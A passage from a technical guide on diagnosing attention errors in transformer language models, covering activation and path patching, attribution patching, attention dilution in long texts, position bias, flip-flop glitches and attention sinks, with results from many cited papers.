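In the first row, the head read the wrong token, so the next step is to find out why that token scored so highly. In the second, the head read the right token, but an earlier layer had put the wrong information there, so studying this head's scores would not explain the error. In the third, either patch alone recovers only a fifth to a quarter of the gap, although both together would close it. Low recovery from patching the weights therefore doesn't rule them out as a cause.

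### Two directions of patching

All the patches so far copied activations from the correct run into the faulty one. This is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Noising copies activations from the faulty run into the correct one, and tests whether the right answer needs that component to work properly. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

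They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The other input is random words. Denoising the head doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, so denoising finds only the neuron. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both.

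The reverse happens when either of two heads can do the same job alone. Noising one of them changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either restores the answer. A real fault may involve both arrangements, so both experiments are worth running. If denoising a head has no effect but noising it breaks the correct run, the head is probably necessary, but something else is also wrong in the faulty run.

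### Path patching

When a head attends to the wrong token, the researcher needs to know which earlier component caused the error. Ordinary patching cannot show this directly, because changing a component's output affects every later component that reads it. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching, which limits the change to one route. For example, the researcher can change an earlier head's contribution to a later head's query without changing its contributions to other components.

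GPT-2 small's way of choosing between names shows why it matters how earlier heads influence a later head's attention. In the last few layers, "Name Mover" heads copy a name from the sentence to the output. Earlier heads detect that one name occurs twice. Four "S-Inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 then read from the name's second occurrence and write a signal at the final position. The Name Movers' queries include this signal, which lowers their attention to the repeated name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) reports that the signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the other name, and to a lesser extent which name it was. So if a Name Mover copies the repeated name by mistake, the cause may be a missing signal in its query rather than a problem at either name.

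To find out why a head attends to the wrong token, the researcher patches the route into the head's query, then the routes into its keys, and records the head's attention weight on the right token. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using internal quantities like this weight as measures alongside the logit difference. If patching the query route restores the weight, something went wrong at the position the head attends from. If patching the route into a competing token's key restores it, something at that token attracted the head. Patching the route into the values cannot change where the head attends.

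*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test a simple, popular account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan ... N", they raise the probability of "athan". In this account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then searches for a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies it. Of the induction head's three inputs, the query and the value should therefore depend only on the token at their own position, and the key on the earlier head.

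They tested these claims in a small two-layer model by replacing everything that should not matter, if the claim is right, with material from a different text. The model's loss on each token should then stay the same. On their scale, 100% means no change, and 0% means the claim does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. The claim about values scored 64%, the one about queries 49% and the one about keys 53%. Tested together, the three claims scored 28%.

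The researchers then let other first-layer heads contribute what they computed from the token at each position. The value score rose to 86% and the query score to 73%, but the key score reached only 56%, which suggested that the keys also depended on information from earlier in the text. The heads' attention patterns fitted the explanation well, but testing the inputs separately showed where it was incomplete.

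### Attribution patching and AtP*

Each patch needs its own run of the model, and large models have a great many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla 70B, which has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass:

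$$\text{estimated effect} = (n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{this}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Here $n_{\text{this}}$ is a component's output in the run that receives the patch, $n_{\text{other}}$ is its output in the other run, and $L$ is the logit difference. The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes when the output changes slightly, and the formula assumes this rate stays constant from $n_{\text{this}}$ to $n_{\text{other}}$.

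For queries and keys, this assumption often fails because softmax saturates. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and in the faulty run the wrong one's score is higher by 6. The right token then has a weight of 0.0025, and small changes to the scores hardly affect it. In the correct run, the right token's score is higher by 2, which gives it a weight of 0.88, so a real patch would raise its weight by about 0.88. The gradient in the faulty run is only about 0.0025 per unit of score, so over a change of 8 units, attribution patching predicts a rise of 0.02, which is too small by a factor of about 45. When used to look for attention faults, the method is therefore likely to miss a head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token.

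The improved method, AtP\*, fixes this by computing the softmax exactly. It inserts the other run's query or key, recomputes the attention weights, and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of $L$ with respect to them. The linear approximation covers only the part of the model after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cases where a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to the logit difference but also causes a later layer to subtract 0.9. The true effect is 0.1, but if the approximation overstates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimate is only 0.01. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that cancellation is less likely to hide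 a component.

Kramár and colleagues compared several fast methods by the number of forward passes each needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching clearly beat the alternatives, and AtP\* improved on it further. In one test on Pythia-12B, most of that improvement came from the softmax correction. They recommend using these methods to make a shortlist, then actually patching the components on it, starting with those with the highest estimated effects. To check for missed components, they patch random groups of the remaining ones, which puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

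The method in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) needs only a single forward pass, with no patches or gradients. It divides credit for the output among earlier components and traces it back through queries, keys and values. On GPT-2 small, it recovered the three known connections between heads in the name task, including which input each one used, and gave the most credit to the right name in 97% of prompts. It takes much less compute than path patching, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing a component, so its results for an unfamiliar fault still need testing with patches.

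### What can go wrong

The second input can change which heads an experiment finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of producing it for the name task, replacing a name with another name and adding random noise to the name's vector. On normal prompts, the Name Movers gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it after replacing the name. The noise also made a helpful head in the first layer appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that did not occur in training, and they recommend replacing tokens wherever possible.

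It also matters which token the researcher replaces. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching single heads found three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three Name Movers. An experiment with one kind of pair may therefore miss important heads. (The list of heads they compared against itself came from patching and manual inspection, so these figures measure agreement with earlier work and not with a known truth.)

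Researchers sometimes have no suitable second input and use ablation instead of patching. Setting a head's output to zero is simple, but it also removes whatever the head normally contributes regardless of the text, which later layers may rely on. If a head adds 5 to some quantity on average and 5.2 on a particular input, zero ablation removes the full 5.2, while mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, removes only the 0.2 specific to that input. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, treats zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction and keeps it for cases without a contrasting pair of inputs. Mean ablation is usually better than zero ablation, but patching is more precise than either because it changes only what differs between the two inputs.

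With any of these methods, later components may compensate for the change, an effect called self-repair or the "Hydra effect". *Interpretability in the Wild* describes backup heads that normally do little in the name task but start copying the right name when researchers disable the Name Movers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit difference lowers the difference by only 0.6, and a researcher may dismiss the head as unimportant. To avoid this, researchers can patch only the direct path from the head to the output, holding later components at their original values, or ablate the head and its suspected backups together.

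Some heads make the right answer less likely even when nothing is wrong. GPT-2 small has "Negative Name Movers", which lower the logit of the name that the ordinary Name Movers promote, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. Removing one can turn a narrowly wrong answer into a right one even if that head did not cause the error. A simple check is to remove the same head in the correct run. If the logit difference rises by about as much there, the head does not explain why the two runs differ. Probability is a poor measure for finding such heads. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Using this measure, they missed one of the two Negative Name Movers that they found with the logit difference.

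Finally, a large drop in accuracy after ablating certain heads is stronger evidence that they are responsible if ablating comparable heads doesn't cause a similar drop. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) selects heads by where they attend, ablates them as a group, and compares the result with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. In a model with 51 million parameters that had to recall a code word, ablating four selected heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four random heads from the same layer made no difference. The evidence from larger models is weaker. Three models with about a billion active parameters scored only 1% to 5% on the artificial repetition test before ablation, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Xu also trained the small model six times with different random seeds. All six versions learned the task, but each relied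 on different heads, so a list of responsible heads from one model may not hold for another with the same architecture and training data.

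## Checking causes tied to length and position

Patching can show that a head attended to the wrong token, but not why that token scored so highly. Some common causes are worth checking before decomposing the scores, starting with the length of the text and the position of the relevant passage. A head may attend to a sentence in a short text but miss it in a long one, or miss it only when it is in the middle. Editing the prompt is enough to test for both.

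### How long texts dilute attention

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, and the right token's score exceeds the score of every other token by the same amount, $g$. Softmax then gives the right token a weight of

$$A = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

If the right token's lead in score, $g$, is 5, this weight is about 0.60 in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.015 in a text of 10,000. In the longer text, each of the other 9,999 tokens has a weight of about 0.0001, but together they have more than 98% of the total. To keep a weight of 0.60 there, the right token would need a lead of about 9.6. Every tenfold increase in length raises the required lead by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

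Researchers call this effect dilution, dispersion or attention fading. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every softmax head that reads the whole text must eventually lose its focus this way. A trained model has a fixed vocabulary and fixed parameters, so its attention scores stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no attention weight in a text of $n$ tokens can exceed $e^\delta / n$, which approaches zero as the text grows.

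The text length at which dilution matters depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in its heads. The average spread was 5.69, which lets a head put at most 7% of its attention on a single token at that length. But the largest was 14.78, enough for a head to put half its attention on one token in a text of 2.6 million tokens. The proof therefore doesn't show that dilution caused any particular error at, say, 8,000 tokens.

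They also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, and its attention spread out more evenly as the sets grew. Dilution doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because sharpening the attention helped only a little. When the weights were too spread out, the researchers lowered the softmax temperature, which means dividing all the scores by a number below 1. This raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 only to 57.7%. Their method of choosing the temperature was ad hoc, but they also point out that the wrong item sometimes had the highest score. Sharpening cannot fix that, because it moves weight towards whichever token already scores highest.

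### What changes to softmax show about the cause

If the required lead grows with the logarithm of the length, multiplying the scores by $\log n$ should counteract dilution. *TabICLv2*, a 2026 paper on a model for data tables, cites a theoretical finding that such scaling is necessary to keep attention sharp as texts grow. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) tested the scaling on translation. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones, which is where dilution should matter.

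In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) gave a 162-million-parameter model a separate multiplier for every text length up to 1,024 tokens and let training set them all. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. He then trained models with this scaling built in and tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number from a long text. The standard model failed beyond short texts, while the rescaled one often succeeded at about ten times its training length. At 8,000 tokens, every attention head in the standard model put almost no weight on the number. Across the models, more weight on the number generally went with successful retrieval.

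However, Nakanishi had also changed a setting of the rotary position embeddings in every model, without retraining. This made the standard model worse even on short texts, so part of the gap may reflect how much the change harmed each model. He also replaced softmax in a model that had already finished pretraining, which comes closer to changing only dilution, although some fine-tuning followed. Retrieval improved substantially but remained well below the level of the model trained with scaling from the start. Dilution was probably one cause of the failures, but the parameters a model learns with ordinary softmax also seem to matter.

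Another remedy is to give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with a function that does this for every token whose score is below a threshold. They also developed an adaptive version that learns how to rescale the scores with length. They trained 420-million-parameter models on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested them on two retrieval tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

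| Type of attention | Easier task, 2K tokens | Easier task, 8K | Harder task, 2K | Harder task, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 11.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Softmax with $\log n$ scaling | 99.8 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 14.8 |
| Sparse | 99.8 | 21.6 | 99.4 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive sparse | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 25.4 |

Rescaling removed most of the errors on the easier task, as expected if dilution caused them. On the harder task, even the best method failed three times out of four at 8,000 tokens, so those errors must also have had another cause. Allowing zero weights without rescaling helped little on either task.

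Ordinary softmax can also do well on texts far longer than those in training. In another experiment from the same paper, small models trained on 64-token sequences had to look up values by their keys. The softmax model was 97.8% correct at 64 times the training length and 80.2% at 256 times, but only 3.0% at 1,024 times, where the adaptive sparse model scored 95.3%.

The position encoding, which represents where tokens are, can also cause incorrect attention. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) compares several encodings with and without $\log n$ scaling. Scaling improved retrieval from long texts with almost all of them, but the same encoding did best either way. A bad encoding and dilution can therefore each cause errors, and fixing one may not fix the other.

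### Flip-flop strings and attention glitches

In a long text, a head may have to find one relevant token among filler or pick the right one from many similar tokens. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task that tests both. A flip-flop string is a series of "write", "ignore" and "read" instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the model must give the digit that followed the most recent "write". In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. A single head could solve this by always attending to the latest "write".

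The transformers trained on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The main model had six layers and 19 million parameters. The transformers could appear to learn the task perfectly when tested on new strings of the same kind, but they made occasional, unpredictable errors on strings with 98% or 10% "ignore" instructions. The error rate varied between random seeds, and even between points in a single training run. An LSTM network, which reads text in order and updates a memory as it goes, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with one-twentieth of the training data.

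All the strings had the same length, but the two tests posed different problems. With 98% "ignore", a string contains only three or four "write" instructions on average, and the latest may be hundreds of symbols back. With 10% "ignore", it contains about 115 "write" instructions, and the model has to tell the latest from all the others. A model that attended only to the last few tokens would fail the first test but not the second, so a short memory can't explain all the errors.

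Liu and colleagues proposed two main mechanisms, dilution and sharp attention to the wrong "write". They proved that the second can happen in a simplified one-layer model unless its matrices satisfy an exact condition. When they penalised spread-out attention during training, errors fell by about a factor of ten, which suggests that dilution had contributed. But some errors remained, and in one example the sharpened attention was concentrated on an early "write" instead of the latest one.

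More varied training data helped most. When the researchers trained the same architecture on a mixture of strings with 10%, 90% and 98% "ignore" instructions, it made far fewer errors, and in 6 of 25 runs they found none. More training data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks helped much less. The architecture could therefore handle the task at this length, but training on the original data did not reliably produce a network that did. Liu and colleagues called the errors "attention glitches" and suggested that these glitches cause some reasoning errors in ordinary language models, but did not test this.

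Later work has mostly examined why the latest "write" is hard to find. Attention sums the values it reads, and a sum is the same in any order. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) suggests that the attention weights must therefore depend strongly on position. It also shows that state space models, which carry a memory forward as LSTMs do, can represent the task at any length. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) states that soft attention with fixed numerical precision cannot locate the most recent "write" in general. This claim is compatible with good results at 512 symbols because it covers strings of every length. The limitation may also explain why position encodings that favour recent tokens work well in practice.

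*PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for near-perfect accuracy if the position encoding depends on the content of the text and numerical precision grows slowly with length. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a solution. *TRA* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that standard attention puts information about meaning and position in conflict because both act through the same score. This conflict, like dilution, could explain why a head attends to an outdated instruction or variable value.

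### Why position matters even at a fixed length

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that accuracy changed drastically when they moved the relevant document. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude did best when it was near the beginning or the end, so a plot of accuracy against position was U-shaped. The researchers called this "lost in the middle". Because the finding was about the models' answers, it didn't establish whether attention was responsible or what had caused the pattern.

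One possible cause is the causal mask, which stops tokens from reading later ones. Take a four-token text and a two-layer model in which every head gives equal weight to all the tokens it can read, and ignore residual connections for now. In the second layer, the last token gives each position a weight of 0.25. But the first layer has already spread the first token's information. It makes up all of what the first position holds, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. The first token's share at the last position is therefore

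$$0.25 \times (1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0.52$$

The shares of the other three tokens are 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. An attention map of the last token would show equal weights in both layers, although the first token has more influence than the others combined.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the bias toward early tokens grows with depth. In a model with only attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Position encodings can counteract this by favouring nearby tokens. ALiBi, a common type, subtracts a penalty $m$ from the score for every token of distance, so the weights fall exponentially as distance grows. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This also favours nearby tokens if a head mainly uses the dimensions that rotate slowly,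 but much more weakly than ALiBi does.

With ALiBi, the two effects together make influence peak at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens, where $t$ is the number of layers. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.5, the peak is 37 tokens back, and doubling the number of layers doubles this distance. A head can therefore favour nearby tokens in every layer while the model as a whole relies most on tokens further back.

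Real models don't rely entirely on the first token, partly because residual connections carry each token's own information forward unchanged. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues added these connections to the theory in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026). They found that the mask, residual connections and position encoding together often produce a U-shape. Chowdhury reports that their predictions correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with measurements from trained models. But they also took the strength of the residual connections from trained models, so this result can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

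### Architecture or training data?

Chowdhury tried to separate them by examining a 24-layer Qwen2 model before training. He measured how strongly a small change at each input position affected the model's final vector. Influence was high at the start, low in the middle and high at the very end, with or without rotary embeddings. The pretrained version had the same broad U-shape, plus sharp peaks. When he joined excerpts together, these peaks lined up with the boundaries between documents.

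This is good evidence that a U-shape in influence doesn't require training, but it doesn't show that the architecture explains the U-shape in accuracy. Chowdhury says his measure does not directly indicate retrieval accuracy. The peak at the end in his theory also covers only the final token, while the last document in a prompt may be many tokens earlier. The result with rotary embeddings doesn't carry over to trained models either. Queries and keys are random before training, so rotating them makes no systematic difference. Once the model has learned queries and keys that match, rotating them can change the attention score a lot.

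Other experiments held the architecture fixed and changed the training data. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those that had to recall only the last one to seven words were better at the words nearest the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks at once developed a U-shaped recall curve. A one-billion-parameter Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

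Architecture also mattered. When the task was to recall the whole list, a recurrent network, which also reads in one direction, favoured early words, but T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. Disrupting the layers that had strong attention sinks on the first token removed the advantage of early words in the GPT-2 models.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with very small networks. When the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training texts, deeper networks still favoured early positions, a bias that must come from the architecture. Networks favoured both the beginning and the end, giving a U-shape, only when the answers in training were always at one of the two. Even then, a network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning.

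*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes a stricter test, using eight pretrained models that researchers can fine-tune to search for documents. Before fine-tuning, the encoders slightly favoured early text and the decoders favoured late text, although the causal mask alone would predict that decoders favour early text. The experiment varies where the relevant text appears in the training data, so training sometimes has to reverse a model's initial preference.

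Most plausibly, architecture gives a model an initial bias, which training can strengthen, weaken or reverse. The evidence comes mostly from models with a billion parameters or fewer, and Salvatore and colleagues found a weaker U-shape in their largest model, so the bias of any other model has to be measured. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes the problems that the causal mask creates for information flow as still lacking practical solutions.

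### Testing a particular failure

**Vary the length.** Start with a short prompt that the model answers correctly and add neutral filler before the relevant passage. The distance from the passage to the question then stays the same, which matters for encodings based on distance. Record the head's score for the right token, its scores for the filler and the right token's weight. (It is best to leave out the first token, which is often an attention sink.) If dilution is the cause, the right token keeps its lead in score while its weight falls. In the simple case with equal rivals, the ratio of its weight to all the other weight is

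$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{e^g}{n-1}$$

so it should roughly halve each time the text doubles in length. If the lead shrinks instead, the extra text has changed the query or the keys, and dilution is at most part of the explanation. The first version of this test should stay within the model's training length, because longer texts also contain distances that the position encoding may never have handled.

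**Moving the relevant passage** by swapping it with filler of the same number of tokens changes its position while keeping the length fixed. In their version of this test, Wu and colleagues put the same item at two positions, with the right label beside one of them, then swapped which position had the right label. Any systematic difference in accuracy had to come from position.

If the head's score for the right token changes, the cause could be either the position encoding or the features in the query and key. With rotary embeddings, one can save the query and key before rotation, then recompute the score with different position numbers. If this reproduces the change, the encoding is enough to explain it. If the answer changes but the head's scores do not, the cause may be another head or position bias from earlier layers.

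A failure may involve both length and position, so it helps to test them together. Nakanishi placed his seven-digit number at five depths in texts of each length, with 1,000 trials per combination. Dilution should lower accuracy at every depth as the text grows, while position bias should make accuracy lower at some depths than at others in texts of the same length.

**Replacing filler with similar passages** tests for competition from content. The text length and the position of the right passage stay fixed, but some filler is replaced with text that resembles the right passage and gives a different answer. A few strong competitors can reduce the right token's weight as much as thousands of weak ones. Suppose the right token has a weight of 0.60 in a text of 10,000 tokens and scores 9.6 higher than each filler token. If one filler token is replaced with a token that scores only 1 less than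 the right token, the right token's weight falls to about 0.49. The new token takes as much weight as roughly 5,500 filler tokens. If errors appear only with similar passages, the cause is probably competition from their content.

**Sharpening the head** means multiplying all of its scores by the same number, such as 1.5, without changing the rest of the model. If the right token already has the highest score, its weight must rise, and if the model's answer also recovers, dilution becomes a more likely cause. If another token scores higher, sharpening will only increase its advantage over the right token, and the diagnostician has to explain why it scored higher rather than why the attention was spread out.

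| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Filler lowers the right token's weight but not its lead in score | Dilution |
| The score falls when the passage moves, and changing only the position numbers reproduces this | Position encoding |
| The score falls when the passage moves, but changing the position numbers has no effect | Different features in the query or key |
| The answer changes when the passage moves, but the head's scores do not | Another head, or position bias from earlier layers |
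| Similar passages cause errors, but the same amount of filler does not | Competing content |

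## Attention on uninformative tokens: when it is normal and when it is the fault

The tests for length and position leave out the first token of the text because, in many heads, it would get more attention than the right token or any of its competitors. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the marker that opens the text. The model works well even though this marker contains no information about the question. The first token's meaning can't explain the attention it gets, because *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same pattern in sequences of random tokens: 91% of the heads in Llama 3 8B put an average weight of more than 0.3 on the first token, compared with 99% for ordinary text.

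Attention sinks like this are usually harmless and often useful, but a sink can form at the wrong token and disrupt the output. Diagnosing this fault requires knowing what sinks do and how they form.

### Why a head may need a sink

The attention weights for one query must sum to 1, so a head must attend to some token even when none matches its query. If the head spread its weight over irrelevant tokens, it would add a mixture of their values to the residual stream. If a sink's value is close to zero, the head can put nearly all its weight there and add almost nothing.

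Suppose a head can attend to a sink with a score of 5, three tokens with a score of 0, and a fifth token whose score depends on how well it matches the query.

| Last token | Its score | Its weight | Weight on the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 0 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| Strong match | 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Weak match | 4 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The sink's score works as a threshold. The head writes very little until some other token scores near or above 5.

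Barbero and colleagues describe a head of this type in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise it attends to the opening marker. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker the smallest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the marker. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax models need sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger.

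A large weight can therefore have a small effect. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports an example from a model that controls robots from images and instructions. In one early layer, the opening marker received an average weight of 0.780, the language tokens 0.112 and the image tokens 0.012. The marker's value had a length of 0.73, while the median lengths were 6.19 for language and 12.50 for images. Multiplying weight by length gives roughly 0.57 for the marker, 0.69 for language and 0.15 for images. By this crude measure, the marker contributed less than the language tokens, even though it received about seven times their weight.

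### How a token becomes a sink

In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream at the first token are thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early MLP layers, which strongly amplify any vector that points in a certain direction. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so these large values persist through the middle of the network.

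Massive activations affect attention through normalisation, which rescales each vector before the head computes its queries, keys and values. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 3,000 and the others about 1, its root mean square is about 47. Dividing by that turns the large coordinate into 64 and the others into about 0.02. Two tokens with the same massive coordinate therefore have nearly identical vectors after normalisation, whatever else their vectors contained before. Their keys are nearly identical too, and stay the same from one prompt to the next. A head can learn queries that point towards this fixed key, and it can learn to give these tokens a small value vector.

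Gu and colleagues checked whether the first token's high attention score comes from the lengths of the query and key or from the angle between them, since their dot product depends on both. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key is unusually short, which on its own would lower the score. But the angle between this key and the other tokens' queries is small enough that the score is still high.

The order in which massive activations and sinks appear fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. The paper also compared the effect of holding the three massive coordinates at zero or at their usual value with the effect of holding three random coordinates. It concluded that whether massive activations cause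 sinks depends on the architecture.

Other experiments have separated massive activations from attention sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a training change that suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. Someone who finds one should therefore measure the other rather than assume it is present.

### Experiments that move or remove sinks

If heads need a sink because their weights must sum to 1, removing that requirement should remove the sink. Gu and colleagues tested this by training language models with about 60 million parameters. With ordinary softmax, 18% of the heads had a sink on the first token. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, only 0.4% did. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, 30% did. These models predicted text about equally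 well. At one billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07).

They also gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token, with a value vector fixed at zero. With this key, 73% of heads had their sink on it, and none had a sink on the first token. Then they increased the length of the fixed value vector. At the largest setting in one series, only 1.5% of heads still had their sink on the extra key, and 26% had gone back to the first token. This is strong evidence that a sink needs a value that adds little to the head's output, because the extra key could still attract attention as easily as before.

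An attention sink can form whatever the token means, and it doesn't have to be at the first position. When the researchers chose the first two tokens of every training text at random, the sink moved mostly to the second token. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink formed on that token. Sinks also formed with every type of position encoding they tried, and with none. But sinks formed only when training was effective. They emerged after 1,000 to 2,000 steps in the standard setup and disappeared when there was too little training data.

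Another way to test the account is to let a head switch itself off directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate. In its simplest form, the gate is a single number per head and position:

$$o_i' = \sigma(w^\top x_i)\, o_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $w$ is a learned vector, so the current token's residual stream determines how much of the output to keep. Gating reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a 15-billion-parameter model, it also lowered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 6.03 to 5.76. Using the same number of extra parameters for more query heads lowered it only to 5.95.

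A gate's effect on attention sinks depends on its position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment with a gate on the values instead of the output. The largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. A gate on the values scales each token by the same amount for every query, so it can't switch a head off for one query and leave it on for another. The paper's results on its own small models are harder to explain, because gating halved their largest activations but left the sinks about as strong. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), however, reports that a gate on the output reduced both the largest activations and the sinks in Pythia-410M. Gating can evidently make sinks unnecessary, but they don't always disappear when a model is trained with it.

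### Sinks as a guard against over-mixing

These experiments show that heads use sinks to write less. Barbero and colleagues propose that this helps the whole model because a head that attends to a sink doesn't add to the mixing of information between tokens that happens in every attention layer. With enough layers or a long enough text, that mixing makes the tokens' vectors too similar for later layers to distinguish.

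To test whether attention sinks limit over-mixing between tokens, researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. They also predicted that sinks would be more common where the risk of over-mixing is greater. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and increased with the length of the training texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the opening marker an average weight above 0.8 was 46% for the 8B model, 73% for the 70B model and 78% for the 405B model.

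The comparison within the Llama family is weak evidence, because the models differ in depth, number of heads and possibly training. Removing the marker from a small model eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, but the model had never been trained on text without the marker, so some of the increase may have come from the unfamiliar input. A model trained without a fixed marker formed its sink on whatever token came first, and adding a marker made almost no difference to its loss.

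The experiments with sigmoids and gates don't settle whether over-mixing is the reason either. Both changes let a head write almost nothing without a sink, so they would also protect against over-mixing. For diagnosis, the difference between the two accounts matters less than the fact that, under both, a head attending to a sink may be working properly.

### The parallel in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In some of these models, a few patches, often in a uniform background, develop unusually large vectors and attract much of the attention. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes models trained with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. In those models, the large vectors appeared only in the registers.

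Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the cause in trained models. In one version of OpenCLIP, the large vectors appeared after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons consistently had high activations at those patches. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero at every other patch. The chosen patch then developed the large vector and attracted the attention. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, so the neurons they had identified determine where the sink forms.

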